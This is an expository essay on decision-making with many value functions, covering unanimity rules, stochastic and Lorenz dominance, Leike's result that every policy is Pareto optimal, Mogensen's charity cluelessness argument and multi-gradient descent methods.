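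Under the weak form, an approved option is one that dominates the default, so the agent has no approved option exactly when the default is undominated. Suppose the default is picked at random from the 1,024 options in the experiments by Allmendinger and colleagues. With seven value functions, about eight options should be approved on average, since 1,024/128 = 8. But about half of all options are undominated, so about half the time the agent has no approved option. The average is still about eight because poor defaults have a great many improvements, though good ones may have none.

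With twenty value functions, the agent almost never has an approved alternative to the default. An agent that ruled out only dominated options could instead pick nearly any option, including ones that half its value functions rate far below the default.

### Where the model is unrealistic

The assumption of even odds is the least plausible. A default that earlier decisions have already improved will be hard to beat, while one that leaves a street flooding is easy to beat. Options are also rarely random, because people usually design proposals to please those who can block them. If each of ten independent functions has a 90 percent chance of rating a proposal above the default, all ten will do so 35 percent of the time. If the chance is 30 percent, all ten will do so about six times in a million.

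The model also leaves out indifference. Many value functions are indifferent to most changes, and under the weak form of the rule an indifferent function doesn't block a change. Suppose there are a hundred independent functions, and each has a 90 percent chance of being indifferent to a given change, a 5 percent chance of ranking it as better, and a 5 percent chance of ranking it as worse. Each function then allows the change with probability 0.95, and the rule approves about 0.6 percent of changes, compared with about one in 10^30 when no function is ever indifferent.

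Under a bell curve, private disagreements have no upper limit, so for almost any option, a large enough set will include a value function that assigns it a large loss. If the private parts are bounded, a large enough shared part outweighs all of them. For example, if each gain is S + P_i, where S is standard normal and every P_i lies between −1 and 1, the rule approves every option with S above 1, which is about 16 percent of options, even with infinitely many functions.

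A list of separate options is a poor model of choices that vary continuously, such as how much to spend on each of a hundred services. For these choices, the agent can look for a small adjustment that raises every value function at once, rather than rely on a randomly drawn option happening to do so.

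## Large sets that still agree and large sets that agree on nothing

The infinite admissible sets that economists work with can approve many options because the value functions in them share a structure. Randomly drawn value functions lack this structure. Each independent one halves the number of approved options, so an infinite set of them might be expected to approve nothing.

### Agreement about money

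Suppose the town cares only about its yearly income from the pasture, which it currently rents out for grazing. The planner knows that more income is never worse, but doesn't know how much each extra unit is worth. The admissible set then contains every value function that never falls as income rises. One of these functions might depend only on whether the town can pay its debts, while another might give most weight to exceptionally good years.

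Economists say that one lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if every function in this set gives it at least as high an expected value and at least one gives it a higher one. This is the weak form of the unanimity rule, applied to one particular set. Second-order stochastic dominance uses a smaller set, which contains only the functions that are also concave, meaning that each extra unit of income adds no more value than the one before. Concave functions describe agents who dislike risk. (Some philosophers apply the same tests to uncertainty about which moral theory is right.)

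In the table, a bad, an ordinary and a good year are equally likely. The running totals add up the incomes, starting with the worst year.

| Use of the pasture | Bad year | Ordinary year | Good year | Running totals | Approved by all increasing functions? | Approved by all increasing concave functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing (default) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2, 6, 12 | – | – |
| Hay | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3, 7, 14 | yes | yes |
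| Allotments | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3, 7, 12 | no | yes |
| Campsite | 1 | 6 | 11 | 1, 7, 18 | no | no |

Hay passes the first-order test because its worst, middle and best incomes are each at least as high as those from grazing. Allotments fail it, since a function that depends only on whether income reaches 6 rates them lower than grazing. But every concave function rates them at least as high as grazing, because they earn one unit more in a bad year and one unit less in a good year, and a concave function gives the unit in the bad year at least as much weight. The campsite has a higher average than grazing, 6 against 4, but a concave function that counts no income above 2 gives it (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.7, against 2 for grazing.

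The planner can check infinitely many functions in a few steps because simple ones generate all the others. Any increasing function is a sum, with non-negative weights, of step functions that are worth 1 if income reaches some threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If no step function gives a change a lower expected value, no weighted sum of them does either, so checking the thresholds is enough. To compare hay with grazing, the planner needs to check only the five amounts that appear in either row. Concave functions are generated by ones that equal income up to some cap and stay constant above it, and comparing the running totals tests all the caps at once.

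This also shows how often an infinite set of functions can approve an alternative. Suppose all three incomes from the default and all three from the alternative are independent draws from the same distribution. Sorted by size, the six incomes can interleave in 20 equally likely ways, and the alternative passes the first-order test in 5 of them. All of the infinitely many functions therefore approve the alternative with probability 1/4. With n equally likely outcomes, the probability is 1/(n + 1), however many functions the set contains.

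### Comparing the incomes of whole populations

*On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970) treated measuring inequality as formally the same problem as measuring risk, with the shares of the population with high and low incomes replacing the probabilities of good and bad years. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but according to Aaberge (2017), Atkinson learned of this only after a journal had accepted his paper.

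The main tool is the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of total income goes to the poorest 10 percent of the population, the poorest 20 percent and so on. Kleiber (2005), in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*, draws it for four incomes of 1, 3, 5 and 11. The poorest quarter gets 5 percent of the total, the poorest half 20 percent and the poorest three quarters 45 percent. If all four incomes were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

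Atkinson's theorem concerns two populations with the same average income. Suppose an observer measures each person's well-being with the same increasing concave function of income, then adds up the results. Every such function gives the first population at least as high a total as the second exactly when the first population's Lorenz curve is nowhere below the second's. If the curves cross, some functions give the first population a higher total and others give the second a higher total.

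For example, moving one unit from the richest to the poorest person in Kleiber's example gives incomes of 2, 3, 5 and 10. The cumulative shares rise to 10, 25 and 50 percent, so every concave function ranks the new incomes at least as high as the original ones. Incomes of 2, 2, 4 and 12 give cumulative shares of 10, 20 and 40 percent, so their Lorenz curve crosses the original one. Counting each person's income only up to 2 gives a total of 8 for these incomes and 7 for the original ones, while counting it up to 5 gives 13 and 14.

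The theorem doesn't apply directly to countries with different average incomes. Anthony Shorrocks extended it to them in *Ranking Income Distributions* (1983) by multiplying the height of the Lorenz curve by average income, which gives the generalised Lorenz curve. One population does at least as well as another under every increasing concave function exactly when its generalised curve is nowhere lower. For example, the ordinary Lorenz curves for incomes of 2, 4, 6 and 18 and incomes of 1, 3, 5 and 11 cross. But the running totals are 2, 6, 12 and 30 for the first population and 1, 4, 9 and 20 for the second, so the first has the higher generalised curve and ranks first. A richer population still doesn't rank first if its poorest members are even slightly poorer.

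In real data the curves often cross, but many comparisons are still unanimous. Jenkins (2019), in *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data*, adapted the method to answers that have an order but no natural scale, and found a substantial number of unanimous inequality rankings for life satisfaction in six countries. Researchers estimate the curves from samples, so a small gap between them may be due to chance. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests for this, illustrated with Canadian census data.

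Structure among the options also helps a large set agree. Kleiber shows that if incomes in every country follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model in which a single number controls how unequal incomes are, no two Lorenz curves cross. The infinite set then ranks all the countries by inequality. More flexible models with three or four parameters tend to fit actual incomes better, but under them the set leaves some pairs of countries unranked.

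### Dropping the extreme functions

The campsite example shows how an extreme function can block an attractive option. In *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (2002), Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed a remedy, almost stochastic dominance, which excludes functions that value some units of income enormously more than others.

To apply the first-order version, the planner sorts the outcomes and adds up the sizes of the differences. Compared with grazing, the campsite loses 1 unit in the worst case and gains 2 and 5 in the others, so the loss is 1/8 of the total. If the loss is a fraction ε of the total, with ε less than one half, the option passes under every increasing function whose steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times its gentlest slope. For the campsite that limit is 7, because even if the lost unit is worth seven times as much as each unit gained, the loss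 only cancels the gains. The function that ignores income above 2 has a slope of zero there, so its ratio is infinite and it is excluded.

The planner now has to defend a limit on the ratio, which is a judgment about values. That limit would be a mistake if the town had to pay a debt of 2 each year or lose the pasture, because income below 2 would be disastrous and the extreme function would be close to the true one. But the planner doesn't have to choose a single function or decide whether the right ratio is 2 or 6, because the campsite passes with both.

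### When every computable environment is admissible

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, studied an admissible set whose value functions never all endorse the same improvement. At each step, an agent in an unknown environment chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that selects the next action, possibly at random, given everything that has happened so far. Each possible environment defines a value function, which scores a policy by the total reward the agent can expect from following it there, with later rewards usually counting for less. The admissible set contains the value functions of all environments that a computer program could simulate.

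A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it across these environments. In 2002, Marcus Hutter proved that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its average expected reward over such environments, is Pareto optimal. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

The proof builds what Leike calls "buddy environments", which reward one policy and punish its rivals:

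1. Suppose that a rival policy dominates policy P. The rival must do better than P in some environment, so at some point, after the same history, the two policies behave differently.
2. At the first such point, there is an action that P takes with a higher probability than the rival. Call it A.
3. Construct an environment that reproduces the history up to that point. If the agent then takes action A, the environment gives the maximum reward forever. If the agent does anything else, the reward is zero forever.
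4. P has a higher expected reward than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate P after all.

If P takes action A with probability 0.6 and the rival takes it with probability 0.5, P's advantage is 0.1 times the chance of reaching that point times the value of all the remaining rewards. The environment is computable even if P is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Leike points out that the environment has only finitely many internal states, so limiting the admissible set to finite-state environments does not change the result.

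Since no policy dominates any other, the unanimity rule never permits a change, even if the default policy is to do nothing forever. Learning from experience doesn't help, because any record of past rewards fits some environments that will reward a given next action and others that will punish it.

Giving each environment a weight produces a ranking of policies, but the choice of weights can largely determine the result. For any computable policy that doesn't act at random, Leike constructs weights that make the agent follow it for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. These weights favor environments in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever.

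### Charities and the distant future

Buddy environments are artificial, but a similar problem may affect ordinary decisions about doing good. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation achieves something as good as averting the death of a young child for $757 to $3,197. By that estimate, the price of one wish could do as much good as saving between two and ten young children. Many people conclude that a donor who wants to do the most good should pay for the nets.

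Like Bewley's agent, Mogensen's donor has one measure of value, in this case the good of everyone, and a set of admissible probability functions. The donor follows the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some available alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function. The donor therefore prefers one charity to another only if giving to it has a strictly higher expected value under every function.

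First, the effects of an act continue for as long as there are people, and on any reasonable probability function these long-run effects make up nearly all of the difference in expected value. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that, on a conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future, lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, raising the risk by one part in 10^15 cancels the benefit of saving ten lives.

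The evidence about long-run effects is thin and conflicting. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or parents may have fewer children. Studies disagree about whether the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population could damage the environment, or it could produce more inventions. Each of these changes might slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction.

Third, a donor who respects such evidence should keep a wide range of probability functions, including some on which the nets do more long-run harm than good. Make-A-Wish is then the better choice on some of these functions, so the donor has no preference between the charities. Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. It probably also holds for projects that aim to improve the distant future directly, since there is little evidence that they work.

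Mogensen does not claim to have proved all this. The third step rests on intuition, because no accepted theory explains how wide the set should be for given evidence. Mogensen considers the maximality rule too plausible to rule out, but does not endorse it. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are true, but cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

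Some philosophers reply that unforeseeable effects very probably cancel out in any comparison. That is reasonable when there is no evidence either way, as with whether stepping left or right will cause a storm in a century. With bed nets, however, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and these may not be equally strong.

### Unawareness and the replies of 2026

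DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the argument to unawareness. People are uncertain about the futures they can imagine, and they cannot conceive of many others that matter. A donor in 1800, for example, could not have assigned a probability to nuclear war. DiGiovanni therefore evaluates strategies with a version of expected value that allows for unawareness, and argues that the values are too imprecise to compare. The conclusion covers every strategy, including doing nothing. It applies only to someone who tries to weigh all consequences for everyone, so treating a headache or keeping a promise is still sensible.

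The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited critics to attack this argument. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries. None of the judges (Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton) changed their mind significantly, and they withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000.

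Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that uses random choice. Suppose one act saves 50 people if some claim is true, a second saves 50 if it is false, and a third saves 2 for certain. The chance that the claim is true could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Neither of the first two acts beats the third under every probability function, since each might have only a 1 percent chance of saving 50 people, which is half a person on average. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 25 on average, whatever the chance is, so the third act is ruled out. In general, under standard assumptions, if no probability function rates an act as the best available, some random mixture of the other acts beats it under every probability function.

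This might rule out Make-A-Wish. Mogensen notes that a probability function that rates bed nets badly because of population growth would presumably rate a family-planning charity above Make-A-Wish. If such an alternative always exists, Make-A-Wish is never the best option. Thornley suggests choosing an act that is uniquely best under at least one admissible function. Clifton replies that this is very weak support, because the same act may look terrible under another function. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be best on one view, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development is right on another.

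Other critics object to the maximality rule itself. Suppose the chance that a pause in AI development reduces the risk of extinction is between 45 and 65 percent. The rule permits supporting the pause, opposing it or doing neither, just as it would if the range were 1 to 99 percent. Only the ends of the range matter, even though most of it lies above one half. Defenders answer that the admissible functions carry no weights, so it doesn't matter how many of them favor the pause. That is convincing only if the donor has no view about which functions are more plausible. A donor who excluded implausible functions when drawing up the set can probably make finer distinctions too.

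Magnus Vinding argues that preference should come in degrees. One proposed measure takes the middle of each act's range of expected values and divides the difference between the two middles by the sum of the half-widths of the ranges. An act with a range from −1 to 9 is then better than an act worth exactly 0 to degree 4/5, whereas under the maximality rule neither act is preferred. Mogensen comments that the rule concerns whether one act should be weakly preferred to another, a yes-or-no question that seems to leave no room for degrees. Clifton is doubtful because the edges of the set may be too vague for even a degree of preference to be clear, and because adding the same background event to both acts can reverse the verdict.

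For example, suppose act X has expected values of 3, 0 and 0 under three probability functions, and act Y has 1, 1 and 1. The middles of the ranges are 1.5 and 1, which favors X. If something unrelated to the choice adds 0, 3 and 0 to both acts, X has 3, 3 and 0, with a middle of 1.5, and Y has 1, 4 and 1, with a middle of 2.5, so the measure now favors Y. The unanimity rule cannot reverse in this way because it depends only on the differences between the acts, which stay the same.

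Another essay that shared second place, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a version of "bracketing", in which the donor sets aside the people for whom the effects are unclear. Among those who remain, one act is preferable to another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This restores agreement by removing members from the set. DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing would help much in practice, because nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

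*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a shortlisted entry by Jim Buhler, raises a problem for the unawareness argument. If people understand some decisions well enough to trust their best guess and others too poorly, there must be a line between the two, and it is unclear where. DiGiovanni accepts that the line is hard to locate but places promoting the good of everyone on the poorly understood side. Buhler replies that even that aim can justify a choice in at least some contrived situations.

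### What keeps a large set useful

Adding one function to an infinite set can be enough to block every option. Suppose someone wants the town to be poor, so the planner adds a function that falls steadily as income rises. Any option that passes the first-order test has a higher average income than the default, so it scores worse than the default under the new function, and the planner can no longer approve hay. The previous functions gave different values to an extra unit of income, but none gave it a negative value.

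Whether the members of a large set all endorse any change therefore depends on how much they can disagree about which changes are improvements. For each difference in behavior, Leike's set contains one environment that rewards it and another that punishes it, so no change is an improvement in all of them. The donor's probability functions are an intermediate case. Under all of them, saving a child is better than granting a wish if everything else is equal, but each also includes a long-run effect that can be positive or negative and is large enough to reverse the ranking.

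An agent can restore agreement by limiting the size of the disputed part. Leshno and Levy do this by limiting how much more one unit of income can be worth than another. To restore agreement about the charities, the donor would have to be sure, on Bostrom's figures, that the choice changes the risk of extinction by less than about one part in 10^15, and no evidence about bed nets is that precise.

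The limit could instead come from the donor's values. About 130 million people are born each year. If the donor counts each year's births 1 percent less than those of the year before, the whole future is worth about 13 billion lives. A change in extinction risk would then have to be nearly one in a billion to offset ten lives, and such a large effect from a $7,500 donation seems implausible. Disagreement about population growth over the next few decades could still prevent a verdict. Mogensen notes that most philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats people as less important just because they live later.

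## Directions that improve every value function at once

Value functions that disagree about large changes may still agree about small ones. Suppose a town can raise or lower each of its budgets by any amount. To apply the unanimity rule to a small change, the planner only needs to know how fast each value function rises or falls as each budget changes.

These slopes, one for each quantity the agent can vary, form the function's gradient. Suppose the planner can adjust two budgets, for parking and for trees. An extra unit of money for parking raises the income function by 9 and lowers the quiet function by 1. An extra unit for trees raises quiet by 3 but lowers income by 2, because the trees take up some parking spaces. The income gradient is (9, −2) and the quiet gradient is (−1, 3).

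To find the effect of a small step, the planner multiplies each part of the step by the matching slope and adds the results, which gives the dot product of the step and the gradient. Spending 0.01 more on parking and 0.02 more on trees changes income by 9 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.05 and quiet by −0.01 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.05. Both functions rise, so (1, 2) is a common improvement direction. A direction along which either function has zero slope doesn't count, because that function might fall slightly over a step of any nonzero length.

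The common improvement directions are those that lie within 90 degrees of every value function's gradient. They form a cone, for the same reasons as the preferred directions in Nau's account of incomplete preferences. The cone applies only at the agent's current position and changes as the agent moves. In the example, it contains every step that increases both budgets and adds between a third and four and a half times as much to trees as to parking.

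The average of the two gradients is (4, 0.5), which lies outside the cone. A step in that direction, 0.04 on parking and 0.005 on trees, raises income by 0.35 but lowers quiet by 0.025.

### When no direction works

A theorem published by Paul Gordan in 1873 gives the condition under which the cone is empty. As Border (2020) states it in *Inequalities and alternatives*, exactly one of two things is true. Either some direction has a positive dot product with every gradient, or some combination of the gradients with non-negative weights, not all zero, equals zero. Dividing the weights by their sum makes the combination a weighted average.

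For one half of the proof, suppose a weighted average of the gradients is zero. Then for any step, the same weighted average of the gains is zero, so the gains cannot all be positive. If the quiet gradient were (−3, 2/3), for example, weights of 1/4 on income and 3/4 on quiet would give an average of zero, so no direction would improve both.

A set of functions can be deadlocked even when no two of them are opposed, so checking them in pairs is not enough. Take three gradients of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. For any two of the functions, some direction improves both, but the three gradients add up to zero, so no direction improves all three. By Carathéodory's theorem, any deadlocked set of gradients in d dimensions contains a deadlocked subset of at most d + 1 gradients.

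### The best common direction

All the weighted averages of the gradients together form their convex hull. In the example, this is the line segment between (9, −2) and (−1, 3). The point on it closest to zero is (1, 2), which has weights of 0.2 on income and 0.8 on quiet. This shortest vector in the hull, called s here, is always the best common direction, for the following reasons:

1. Take any gradient g. The straight line from s to g stays inside the hull.
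2. If the dot product of s and g were smaller than that of s with itself, the first part of this line would lead to a shorter vector than s. That is impossible, because s is the shortest.
3. So the dot product of s with every gradient is at least the square of the length of s. Unless s is zero, every function rises in the direction of s, which also proves the other half of Gordan's theorem.
4. Per unit of distance, moving along s raises every function by at least the length of s. No direction guarantees more, because the smallest gain cannot exceed the weighted average of the gains, and the weights that produce s limit that average to the length of s.

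The guaranteed gain per unit of distance therefore equals the length of the shortest vector. In the example, this is √5, or about 2.24, for both functions.

Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, proposed a method of this kind that needs no weights or ordering for the different goals. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, gave a way to construct the common direction and proved that repeated steps lead to a point where Gordan's weights exist. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, explain the link between the two ways of looking at the problem. Finding the largest worst-case gain, with a penalty for long steps, is the mathematical dual of finding the shortest vector. (These authors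 minimise costs, so they step in the opposite direction.)

The cone, like the set of approved options, doesn't depend on the scale of any value function, but the best direction does, so choosing it requires a common scale. If the planner divides the income function by ten, its gradient becomes (0.9, −0.2), and the shortest vector becomes about (0.58, 0.34). The planner now spends more on parking than on trees. The method favors whichever function has the smaller slopes, as *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) also points out.

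The best direction also depends on how the agent measures the size of a step. A one-unit change in parking money might not count as the same size as a one-unit change in tree money. The same issue arises in neural networks, whose adjustable numbers come in blocks with different scales. *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) extends the method to other measures of step size.

### How many directions work, whether any does, and how much they gain

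A direction that improves every value function can exist even when very few random directions do so, and the share that do can be a poor guide to the size of the gain.

For two gradients at an angle φ, the share of directions that improve both functions is (π − φ)/2π. Each function improves along half of the circle of directions, and the two halves overlap in an angle of π − φ. The share is the same in higher dimensions, because only the part of a step that lies in the plane of the two gradients affects either function. It is one half for gradients that point the same way, a quarter for perpendicular ones and zero for opposite ones. The income and quiet gradients are 121 degrees apart, so about 16 percent of directions improve both. With m perpendicular gradients, the share that improves all m functions is 1/2^m, the same as for m independent functions and a list of options.

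If the number of gradients N is at most the number of dimensions d, and the gradients are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some direction always improves every value function at once. The planner can find a step that raises every function by exactly 1 by solving N linear equations in d unknowns.

For larger N, there is a formula by J. G. Wendel for random gradients that are as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, write the probability that a common direction exists as

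P = [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)] / 2^(N−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 coin tosses.

The formula follows from a counting argument. If the lines along which the N gradients lie are fixed and a coin toss decides which way each gradient points, there are 2^N equally likely patterns. A pattern has a common direction exactly when some step has a positive dot product with every gradient in it. The boundaries perpendicular to the gradients divide the space of steps into regions, and each region corresponds to one such pattern. For three gradients in a plane, the boundaries are three lines through a point, which form six regions, so 6 of the 8 patterns have a common direction, a probability of 3/4. Ten gradients in a plane give 20 regions and 1,024 patterns, a probability of about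 2 percent.

When there are twice as many value functions as dimensions (N = 2d), the probability that some direction improves all of them is exactly one half. It falls quickly as functions are added, so with 10 dimensions it drops from one half for 20 functions to about 0.05 percent for 40. Hug and Schneider show that the change becomes sharper as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 dimensions, the probability is about 99 percent for 170 functions and about 2 percent for 230.

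This threshold of two functions per dimension is higher than the one for yes-or-no choices, where typically no plan has every function's approval beyond about 0.833 functions per choice. A planner who can adjust a budget by any amount has more ways to avoid a veto than one who can only accept or reject it.

Wendel's formula holds even if the gradients are dependent. In *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) give a new proof that assumes only that the gradients are almost always in general position and that reversing any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They move the gradients gradually from one arrangement to another and show that whenever one sign pattern loses its common direction, another gains one, so the number of patterns with a common direction stays the same.

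The second assumption is unrealistic for most admissible sets. It means that each function is as likely to rise as to fall in a given direction, regardless of how the other functions change. Functions with more in common will often share an improving direction even when their number is well above Wendel's threshold.

For m perpendicular gradients of length 1, the shortest vector in the hull is their average, which has length 1/√m. With a hundred such gradients in a hundred dimensions, the planner can easily calculate a direction that raises every function by a tenth of what that function could gain if it were the only one. Only about one random direction in 10^30 improves all the functions, so an agent that tries directions at random would wrongly conclude that no such direction exists.

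### Value functions that lie close to an estimate

An agent often has a good estimate of the gradient and admits every function whose gradient is close to it. Suppose all the admissible gradients have length 1 and lie within an angle θ of the estimate, where θ is less than 90 degrees. Although there are infinitely many such gradients, moving in the direction of the estimate raises every admissible function at a rate of at least cos θ per unit of distance. No other direction has a better guarantee. If θ is 60 degrees, the guaranteed rate is one half, regardless of the number of dimensions.

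A random direction improves all these functions only if it lies within 90° − θ of the estimate. In high dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the estimate, so the share that do this falls roughly as (cos θ)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For θ = 60°, the share is one sixth in two dimensions, about 7 percent in three and less than one in 10^30 in a hundred.

| Unit gradients | Share of random directions that work | Does any direction work? | Guaranteed gain per unit of distance |
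|---|---|---|---|
| 2 perpendicular | 25% | yes | 0.71 |
| 3 in a plane, 120 degrees apart | 0 | no | 0 |
| 100 perpendicular | one in 10^30 | yes | 0.10 |
| All within 60 degrees of an estimate, 100 dimensions | less than one in 10^30 | yes | 0.50 |

The guarantee here does not weaken as the number of dimensions d grows, because the angle is fixed, but in practice the angle may grow with d. Suppose the estimate has length 1, and the true slope for each budget differs from the estimated slope by an independent error of typical size σ. The squared errors add up, so the total error has length about σ√d. If the planner admits every gradient within that distance of the estimate, the admissible gradients fill a ball. The shortest vector in the ball points along the estimate and has length 1 − σ√d, which is the guaranteed gain.

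With σ = 0.05, the guaranteed gain is 0.75 for 25 budgets, 0.5 for 100, and zero for 400 (d = 1/σ²). With more than 400 budgets, the ball contains zero, so by Gordan's theorem no direction improves every function, even though each slope is still known just as accurately.

Changing fewer budgets at a time may restore agreement. If 40 of the 400 budgets account for 95 percent of the length of the gradient, the planner can leave the other 360 unchanged. Only the errors in those 40 slopes then matter. Their combined length is about 0.05 × √40 = 0.32, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63. This doesn't help if all 400 slopes are equally large, because any k of them have a combined length of √k/20, which equals the length of their errors, 0.05 × √k.

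Even with 400 budgets, a step along the estimate would improve nearly all the value functions whose gradients lie in the ball. A random error is almost perpendicular to the estimate and changes the gain by only about σ, so a typical function in the set gains between 0.9 and 1.1. Even the worst of a million functions with independent random errors would probably gain about 0.75. Unanimity fails because of the rare functions whose errors point almost directly against the estimate.

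Whether these rare functions matter depends on where the errors come from. If the planner knows the center exactly and the functions scatter around it at random, the ball is far too cautious. But if the estimate is itself a noisy measurement, a step along it also follows the noise, and the real gain is typically about 1 − σ²d, where 1 is the predicted gain. That is 0.75 for 100 budgets and zero for 400, where noise alone would be enough to produce an estimate of length 1. The cautious guarantee also reaches zero at 400 budgets.

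### Where local agreement ends

Each step along a common improvement direction raises every function, so after any number of such steps, every function is still higher than at the original default. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, Désidéri's 2009 report on engineering design, calls this the cooperative phase. It lasts until the design reaches the Pareto frontier, where any further gain for one discipline makes another worse off.

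Suppose one value function is minus the squared distance from (−1, 0) and another is minus the squared distance from (1, 0). Each function's gradient points towards its own peak. Anywhere off the segment between the peaks, the planner can improve both functions by moving closer to the segment. On the segment, the gradients point in opposite directions, so the segment is the frontier.

At a height h above the middle of the line, the shortest vector has length 2h, and the share of directions that improve both functions is arctan(h)/π. That share is 25 percent at a height of 1, 3 percent at 0.1 and 0.3 percent at 0.01. As the planner approaches the frontier, the cone of these directions narrows toward zero width and the guaranteed gain shrinks.

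Steps must also become shorter as s, the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, shrinks. If no gradient changes by more than L per unit of distance, a step of length t along the best direction raises every function by at least t|s| − Lt²/2. This bound is positive only for steps shorter than 2|s|/L, and its maximum is |s|²/(2L). Halving |s| therefore reduces the largest guaranteed gain to a quarter.

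A Pareto-stationary point, where no direction improves every function at once, isn't always on the Pareto frontier. For example, every slope is zero at the lower of two hilltops, but a long jump to the higher one would be an improvement. If every function is concave, no available change from a Pareto-stationary point raises all the functions at once.

If the gradients contain errors, the agent runs out of directions that are sure to improve every value function a little before it reaches the frontier. Peitz and Dellnitz (2017), in *Gradient-Based Multiobjective Optimization with Uncertainties*, suppose that the agent knows each gradient only to within an error of length ε. Such an error can turn a gradient of length g by at most arcsin(ε/g), so a direction is safe only if its angle to each estimated gradient is at least that much less than 90 degrees. This narrows the cone of safe directions,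 which hardly matters far from the frontier, where the cone is wide, but can leave no safe direction near it.

The cone provably closes only where the true shortest vector is no longer than 2ε. Errors of up to ε shift every weighted average of the gradients by at most ε, so if the true shortest vector is longer than 2ε, the measured one is longer than ε, and moving along it still raises every true function. With two peaks and an error of 0.1, the planner can always find a safe direction when it is more than 0.1 away from the frontier. Closer than that, some errors may leave no safe direction.

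Peitz and Dellnitz tested this on two similar bowl-shaped cost functions, with an algorithm that covers the stationary points with small boxes. Without errors, the boxes traced a thin curve. With errors of up to 0.1 in each gradient, they filled a band around that curve, using about eight times as many boxes. The loss from stopping in the band was fairly small, and at most points the direction calculated from the inexact gradients was already safe. In the example with two peaks, moving to the frontier from a distance of 0.1 would raise each function by only 0.01. But when the error grows with the number of dimensions, the band also widens, and stopping early may lose much more value.

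### Following common directions in machine learning

Researchers use these methods to train one neural network for several goals. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that many of the methods work for the same reason. If the direction at every step is a weighted average of the gradients and makes no function worse to a first approximation, the network approaches a Pareto-stationary point. After T steps, the smallest length the shortest vector has reached is at most a constant divided by √T, so making that bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. This is also the best possible rate in general for a single function. The guarantee still holds if an agent switches between such methods along the way.

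Methods with this property can still produce very different results. Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict people's income level while narrowing two gaps in its treatment of different groups. The shortest-vector method reached an accuracy of 75.7 percent, with gaps of 61.0 and 7.6 percent. Another method did better on all three measures, with an accuracy of 79.0 percent and gaps of 54.0 and 6.2 percent. It takes a weighted sum of the gradients and finds the nearest direction to it that conflicts with none of them.

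In the parking example, this second method would replace the average gradient, (4, 0.5), with (3.75, 1.25). Per unit of distance, this direction raises income by 7.9 and leaves quiet unchanged, while the shortest vector raises both by 2.24. The new direction lies on the edge of the cone, so it satisfies only the weak form of the unanimity rule, and any finite step along it could lower quiet slightly.

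Some methods stay close to the average gradient without requiring agreement. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes CAGrad, which picks the direction with the best worst-case gain within a fixed distance of the average. In the parking example, if that distance is less than about 20 percent of the average's length, every direction it can choose lowers quiet. Agreement alone also doesn't determine where on the frontier to stop. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proves that its method reaches a stationary point that respects weights chosen by the user.

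Training usually relies on gradients estimated from small samples of data, which biases the shortest vector. Suppose two functions of one variable both have a true slope of 1, and each slope is independently measured as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each measurement is right on average, but the shortest vector is the smaller of the two, which averages 0.75 instead of 1. Liu and Vicente found the same kind of bias in a simulation with two gradients in four dimensions. It shrank as the samples grew and disappeared when they used all the data.

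Noise also slows progress. In *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization*, the main term in the bound for noisy gradients falls as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps. The number of functions affects only the smaller terms. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) contains an AI-generated proof of faster convergence rates for multi-gradient descent with noisy gradients.

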